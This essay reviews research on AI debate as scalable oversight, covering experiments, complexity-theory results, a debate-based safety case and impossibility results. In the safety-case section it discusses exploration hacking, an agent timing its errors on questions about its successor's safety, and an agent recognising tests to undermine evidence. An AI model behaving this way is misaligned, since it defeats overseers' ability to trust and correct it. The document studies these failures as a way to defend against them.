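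Engels and colleagues then used the fitted trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 general Elo points below the system it oversees. They allowed the overseer to work in stages, with each trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one. The estimated success rate for debate was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. This gives no support to the hope that a weak judge can supervise a much stronger debater. However, it is an extrapolation and should not count as a measured failure of debate, since the weakest and strongest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart.

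### The first experiments

Irving and colleagues' 2018 game was much simpler. Two debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to the judge. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins if the liar names a digit first | Honest wins if the liar can change the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
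| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The last column shows how much depends on making the liar commit to one claim. The proof of Theorem 1 includes this rule by having the debaters fix each value as they go. The debaters simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, so they probably played close to optimally, and most of the remaining errors came from the judge. But Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels, not with a single advocate choosing all the pixels, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

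Researchers then moved to natural language, often with QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge usually saw only what they quoted. In the first results, from 2022, one-turn and two-turn debates did not significantly help human judges.

In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues tested human judges again in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and this time debate beat consultancy. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters. Zhang and colleagues add that many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

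In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker models judge these questions, and that choosing more persuasive debaters increased the benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points, while training a lone consultant produced no such gain.

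Part of debate's lead in such comparisons can come from a weak baseline. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, describes an earlier study in which the AI judge believed a lone advocate about 90% of the time. If half the advocates must defend a wrong answer, a judge that trusts them all equally is right only half the time, and almost any other method looks good by comparison. The training study used a better-calibrated judge to avoid this. Elasky and colleagues addressed a related problem by letting the lone advocate argue for whichever answer it thought correct.

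Debate's advantage on these reading questions also shrank when the judge could read the passage. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), extended the experiments to mathematics, coding and logic, where there was no passage to hide from the judge, and found that debate's lead over consultancy was smaller there. Carro and colleagues summarise the same study as finding that debate had little benefit over a judge answering the question directly, and sometimes reduced accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

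### Knowing more and thinking better

Hiding the text from the judge was a substitute for a difference in ability. In 2018, Irving and colleagues wanted to test debaters that were more capable than their judge, but AI systems were still weaker than people at most tasks. They therefore proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacked.

QuALITY debates therefore test whether debate helps a judge who lacks access to the text, rather than one who lacks computing power. A person can read a 5,000-word story in about 20 minutes and then answer the question, and finding the decisive sentence takes time proportional to the story's length. Debate would help such a judge just as much if P and PSPACE were the same class, and if debate failed in this setting, that would not be evidence that they are.

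The hidden-text experiments show that an opponent can bring out evidence that a lone advocate would leave out, which matters whenever an AI system has read more than its overseer. They also test whether judges can recognise good evidence. But they provide very little evidence about whether debate lets a judge settle questions that would take too much computation for the judge to settle alone.

The programming, puzzle and mathematics experiments are better in this respect, since the judge had all the information and was only less able, but none of them is a clean test. A weaker model may fail because it lacks a concept, has seen fewer examples in training or follows instructions badly, and more computing time would not necessarily fix any of these. The mathematics experiment comes closest, because the researchers weakened an existing judge only by reducing its reasoning and the length of its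 response.

### Testing limited computation

In a direct test, the judge would differ from the debaters only in having less time. One suitable task is deciding whether formulas that alternate "there is" and "for all" are true, because an experimenter can choose both the length of a formula and the number of alternations. Existing solvers can supply the right answers for scoring.

Suppose each formula has 60 true-or-false variables, which can be set in about 1.2 × 10^18 ways, and 150 short clauses. Each judge gets the whole formula and ten minutes. One group of judges works alone, another hears a single advocate, and a third hears debates in which one side has to defend the wrong answer. Once the debaters have chosen all the values, a judge who spends two seconds on each clause can check all 150 in five minutes.

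The experimenter could then test directly whether longer debates help by using some formulas with two alternating blocks, one "there is" followed by one "for all", and others with six. Two statements should be enough for the first kind. For the second, two statements would leave the judge to work out the other four blocks alone, so additional statements should help much more. If additional statements helped equally with both kinds, the cause would probably be something other than the mechanism in the proof, such as giving the judge more time to think.

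A solver should play both sides first, so that every move is optimal and any wrong verdict would be due to the judge. Replacing the solver with language models would then show how much accuracy the debate loses through imperfect play. Repeating the experiment with 30, 60 and 120 variables would show how quickly the judge's work grows with and without a debate, and could show at what size debate starts to reduce it.

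The groups need equal budgets, including the time spent reading arguments. Zhang and colleagues calculate such a comparison for checking the product of two matrices. Using assumed figures for how demanding each check is, they find that five small random checks can meet their accuracy targets, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort cannot. Their simulations used only language models, so they did not measure how reliably people do such checks.

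The debates would also have to follow a single line of argument, as in the theorem's game. In the debates that *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes, the judge evaluates the whole transcript and does not have to focus on a single point. A verdict therefore depends less on one mistake, but some questions can become extremely laborious or impossible to settle.

Formulas avoid the difficulties of ordinary language, so a good result with them would still be far from showing that debate works for practical oversight. A second experiment could have judges review a large program for security flaws that the researchers had planted. The debaters and judges would all have the full code, but each judge would have only an hour. If judges working alone found the flaws as often as judges who spent that hour on a debate, debate would have added nothing for programs of that size.

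## Do the classes show reach beyond the judge, or only a necessary condition?

Researchers who accept the same theorems disagree about what those theorems are evidence of. Hubinger takes the most ambitious view in a 2020 post on complexity classes, arguing that the class a method can reach gives some insight into how far beyond human ability the method could go. Hubinger counts a method as reaching a class if, for every problem in the class, a person limited to polynomial time has a strategy that makes the AI system answer correctly, provided training has made the system optimal. The person need not be able to check the answers.

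| Method | How it works | Class reached |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The system copies the person's answers | P |
| Debate | Two systems argue before the person | PSPACE |
| Amplification | The system learns to answer as the person would with help from copies of the system | PSPACE, later raised to EXP |
| Market making | One model predicts what the person will end up believing, while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction | EXP |
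| Debate with cross-examination | Debaters can also question copies of each other | NEXP (yes-answers that a program can check in exponential time) |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | The person can refer to texts too long to read | Every problem that some program can solve |

On this view, amplification and market making look stronger than debate. They also avoid a gap in the case for debate, since theorists have proved that EXP is larger than P but not that PSPACE is.

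However, the ranking describes what each method would achieve if the AI system had no computational limits. If every model has to answer in polynomial time, every method in the ranking stays within P. The order also depends partly on how hard people have looked for proofs. For example, amplification moved up to EXP after a commenter sketched a better strategy for the person to follow.

Rohin Shah, who summarised Hubinger's post in the Alignment Newsletter, draws a more modest conclusion. He takes the theorem to illustrate a mechanism by which debate turns the ability to solve problems in P into the ability to solve problems in PSPACE, and one can hope that debate would amplify a person's abilities in a similar way. He writes that such theorems will not apply directly to real systems but are still a worthwhile check, like a proof that a learning algorithm works under ideal conditions.

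In the comments on the post, Shah finds the proofs for the other methods less convincing than the original proof for debate. In those proofs, the person simulates a program step by step, which Shah doesn't expect to happen in practice with any of these methods. In the debate proof, a two-player game narrows a disagreement, which is closer to the reason people expect honest debaters to win.

Shah's argument is easier to defend than Hubinger's view, and experiments can test it by checking whether narrowing a dispute helps the judge. But the debate proof also relies on simulating a program. The proof covers all of PSPACE only because any PSPACE problem can be turned into a game, and the textbook proof of this repeatedly halves a program's run. Shah's argument works best for questions that already consist of claims and objections, such as whether a contract has a loophole. Those questions may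 matter more in practice than most of PSPACE, but the size of the class adds little to the case for using debate on them.

The commenter who gave the wind turbine example saw no obvious correspondence between the mathematical model and real AI systems, and reasonably asked anyone who thought there was one to describe it in detail. The most detailed answer so far comes from the British government.

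### One part of a safety case

In 2025, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute published an agenda built around safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The team wants some of these arguments to use asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification given enough resources, such as training time, model capacity and good human data. It would combine these proofs with evidence that real training gets close to the result they describe. The team reasons that experiments on current models may be too weak to establish the safety of much stronger ones, while complete formal verification may be too hard.

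*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI company that uses an agent to do AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for about 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a report. The company then resets the datacentre. To argue that the agent will not sabotage the research, the company has to defend four claims.

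| Claim | Main support it needs |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play | Evidence that they are not holding back good strategies |
| Debaters that play close to optimally make few mistakes | A theorem about the protocol, with reliable human input |
| The error rate stays low once the agent is in use | Continued training on new questions |
| The company can tolerate that many errors | Limits on what the agent can do |

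A result like Theorem 1 could support only the claim that near-optimal debaters make few mistakes. Theorem 1 itself is too weak even for that, because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Buhl and colleagues therefore base their example on prover-estimator debate, which needs stable arguments. Chen and colleagues add that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, which may also be unrealistic.

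The claim about training may be harder to establish. A debater could avoid a strong argument throughout training so that it is never reinforced, a problem known as exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to stop training Alice while training Bob further. If her payoff hardly falls, she was probably already playing well. But it would also hardly fall if both debaters were holding back, a serious concern when they are copies of the same model.

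Even a low error rate can be dangerous if the system chooses when to make its errors. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 research questions and gets 1% wrong. Ten random errors might do little harm, but a hostile agent could make all ten on questions about whether its successor is safe. UK AISI makes the same point about guarantees from learning theory, which usually treat the remaining errors as random.

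Buhl and colleagues respond by limiting the damage any one decision can do. Let L be the most one decision can cost and k the number of decisions the agent makes before the company can retrain it. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most a constant times L × k × √T. If L is $1,000, k is 100 and the constant is 1, the limit for 10,000 decisions is $10 million, the same amount the agent could lose by getting every decision wrong. For a million decisions the limit is $100 million, a tenth of what the agent could lose that way. With these figures, the guarantee is useful only beyond 10,000 decisions, and it is never much use if a single decision could be catastrophic.

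Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument this way. They hope that several independent arguments could together make a decent case even if each has flaws. That is plausible as long as the flaws are independent, but an agent that recognises when the company is testing it could undermine several kinds of evidence at once.

Correct answers may not be enough either. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a debate can verify a true claim and still mislead the judge about what the evidence means. For example, an AI system might truthfully report that a drug trial found no significant increase in heart attacks. The judge could confirm this and approve the drug without learning that the trial had only forty patients.

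### Does useful oversight need a large class?

A method can be very useful without reaching a larger class than the judge could alone. Suppose that reviewing an AI-written program takes a judge 100 hours alone but one hour with a debate. In a 2,000-hour working year, the judge could review 2,000 programs instead of 20. Complexity classes ignore constant factors, so they would not reflect this improvement.

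Some guarantees are stated as error rates instead of complexity classes. Zhang and colleagues study a person who checks one AI system's answer in rounds, and their guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose these rates are at most 50% and 5%, the rounds are independent, and the person accepts a claim only if it passes ten rounds. A false claim then gets through at most 0.25% of the time, while a true claim could fail up to 40% of the time, because one mistake by the person is enough to reject it. An employer can compare these figures with the cost of each kind of error, which is much harder to do with the statement that a method reaches PSPACE.

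Stronger AI systems can cancel out a fixed improvement. Suppose AI systems write larger programs each year, so that the time needed to review one without a debate quadruples annually. After a little over three years, a review with a debate would take 100 hours, as long as a review without one takes today. With cross-examination of a circuit, the judge needs to read only two more bits each time the circuit quadruples in size, not counting the work of finding out what the disputed gate does.

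In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving gives an example of what can happen when a system improves but the standard of judgement stays fixed. A Go program trained to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player.

In a narrower sense, then, reach beyond the judge is necessary. If the judge stays the same while AI systems keep improving, a method can keep up only if it can settle questions that the judge could not settle alone. Human judges fit this description fairly well. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of a talk Irving gave in October 2025, points out that human intelligence stays roughly fixed and that tools and institutions improve much more slowly than AI. If the judge is an AI model that developers also keep improving, reach beyond the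 judge may not be necessary, but someone then has to supervise the judge.

This condition doesn't require PSPACE, or any class larger than P. In its basic form, doubly-efficient debate handles only problems that the debaters can solve in polynomial time, so a judge who could solve every problem in P would gain nothing from it. But many problems in P would take a real judge too long to solve, and the number of human judgements this method needs does not grow with the length of the computation. It therefore comes closer to meeting the condition than Theorem 1 does, even though it covers a much smaller class.

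The classes still help identify methods that cannot reach beyond the judge. A system that perfectly imitates a person gives only the answers that person would give, perhaps faster and more cheaply. But imitation learning is the only method in Hubinger's ranking that fails this test, so passing it is weak evidence for debate and no reason to prefer debate to amplification.

### What impossibility results rule out

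Theorems about what a method cannot do are often more useful in practice than theorems about what it can do. A method that fails under favourable conditions will usually fail under worse ones too, but success under favourable conditions may not carry over to others.

Theorem 1 shows that debates with polynomially many statements cannot settle any problem outside PSPACE. Adding cross-examination raises this limit to NEXP by changing the rules of the debate rather than improving the debaters.

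Limiting the debaters' computing power can help or hurt debate, because it makes the truth harder to find but also makes some lies harder to tell. A proof that unlimited liars can defeat a protocol therefore doesn't show that real ones can. Chiesa and colleagues avoid this problem in a recent result about privacy. They show that when human judgement is a black box, a single AI prover cannot convince an overseer while keeping secret some information behind its answer, such as a customer's records. The result extends to debate if Bob's honest strategy is an efficient program that does not use the secret, because the debate can then be turned into a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees.

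Chiesa and colleagues require their debates to withstand only liars with limited computing power. Even this modest requirement is incompatible with privacy, so any stronger one is too. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice reveals the information at the start. To adapt the protocol to keep that information private, developers would have to give up one of its other guarantees or stop treating human judgement as a black box.

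An impossibility proof can also reveal an assumption that someone might drop. The proof against single-prover methods relies on computations in which every answer matters, so Chen and colleagues turned to robust computations.

Obfuscated arguments have similarly shaped research on debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes them as a major obstacle for earlier research, and theorists designed both its protocol and prover-estimator debate to get around them. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the problem could affect any method in which AI systems help supervise other AI systems, including amplification.

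UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, asks for impossibility results as well as guarantees. One problem concerns the estimator in prover-estimator debate, which the existing proof constructs with an exponential-time algorithm. The institute suspects that the exponential running time is unavoidable and asks researchers to prove this or find a counterexample. If it is unavoidable under the current assumptions, researchers will need to find extra assumptions that make a faster algorithm possible.

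### The same objections apply to bad news

A negative asymptotic result may imply nothing about questions of a fixed size. If a theorem shows only that the judge's work must eventually grow faster than any polynomial, the judge might still be able to handle every question anyone asks.

Negative results with explicit numbers avoid this objection. With ten levels of debate, a sensitivity of 4 and a 10% error rate, the lower bound in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* is about 839,000 answers. The bound counts questions put to human judgement rather than steps of computation, so it doesn't depend on whether P equals PSPACE.

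Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* also avoids unproved assumptions about computation. He studies how much a group of agents, including people, must communicate to approximately agree on a list of objectives. He proves that once there are enough agents or objectives, no amount of computing power can eliminate some of the overhead. To apply this result to a particular project, one would still need to know how many agents or objectives are enough.

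Negative results can also be about rare cases. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* argues that if there are key obstacles in theory, they must also exist somewhere in messy, real training. This warning is useful but has limits. Satisfiability, for example, has hard cases that engineers seldom encounter.

An AI system might search for the hard cases. The same write-up contrasts "Adversaria", where capable systems find and exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they meant, with "Basinland", where training that starts close enough to good behaviour tends to move closer to it. In Adversaria, a proof that some arguments can fool the judge comes close to predicting that the judge will be fooled, because a system will search for those arguments. In Basinland, the proof is only a reason to check how often such arguments come up. Nobody knows which world is closer to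 reality, so it is hard to say how much weight to give a negative worst-case result.

Finally, a negative result may depend on a model that leaves out something important. In 1988, Fortnow and Sipser described an oracle with which a single prover cannot settle every problem in coNP. Many theorists took this as a sign that a single prover could not do so without an oracle either, but about two years later the proof that IP = PSPACE showed that it could. Their theorem was correct, but it did not cover proofs that use a program's internal structure instead of treating the program as a black box. Treating a person as a black box is more realistic than treating a program as one.

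These objections weaken positive and negative results differently. A company that relies on a positive theorem has to show that the theorem's assumptions hold for its own systems and questions. A negative theorem refutes only the claim that a method works in general, so someone can still use the method but has to explain what makes their case different. In debate, for example, the arguments might be short enough to check completely, or might not depend on any single piece of evidence.

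### What Irving now expects from theory

Irving has since left the UK AI Security Institute and is now a co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning AI systems more capable than people. In its 2026 launch post, Resolution defines an asymptotic guarantee as an assurance that a training method converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour given enough of resources such as training time and data. Such guarantees exist for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks.

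Resolution does not aim to prove them for neural networks either. It plans to prove theorems that make assumptions about training, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It expects the theorems to provide some confidence even where the assumptions do not strictly hold. Shah gives a similar reason for trusting learning algorithms that work under ideal conditions, but Resolution also commits to narrowing the gap between the assumptions and real training. How much confidence this justifies depends on how much a theorem's conclusion changes when an assumption is slightly wrong. The existing proof for prover-estimator debate allows a deviation of only a few billionths from the best payoff, so being close to the assumptions would not be enough without a better theorem.

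Resolution also concedes that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach its safe outcomes. It describes its theories and proofs as "toy", and says that further experiments could always strengthen the confidence they give. Yet the same post says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". The history of debate suggests that experiments are worth more than that. As Irving told 80,000 Hours, Barnes discovered obfuscated arguments by running debates between people, fixing one flaw after another until she reached one she could not fix. Theorists later modelled the problem mathematically.

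Irving argues for theory because nobody can yet experiment on the systems that worry him most. He says current models manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy falls, whereas people can debate for hours. Experiments with current models may therefore miss problems that would appear in longer debates between more capable systems. A mathematical model can describe those systems before anyone builds them, if it captures the features that matter.

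So far, the models have produced more obstacles than guarantees. Irving told the interviewer that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that AI systems can reliably supervise their own training as they become more capable. He wants researchers to value obstacles as highly as successes, and compares them to the barriers to settling whether P equals NP, which rule out whole families of proofs. An obstacle might point researchers towards a better method, or it might be a reason to slow AI development down. Resolution says it stays independent of AI companies partly because "we might need to yell" if it finds only obstacles.

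Irving also thinks theorists have yet to find the right way to model the systems they want to supervise. In the interview, he describes advanced AI as very fast and equipped with many heuristics, or learned shortcuts that the system may not be able to explain. He says nobody has found a good way to analyse the complexity of such systems, but that researchers might make progress within six months to a year.
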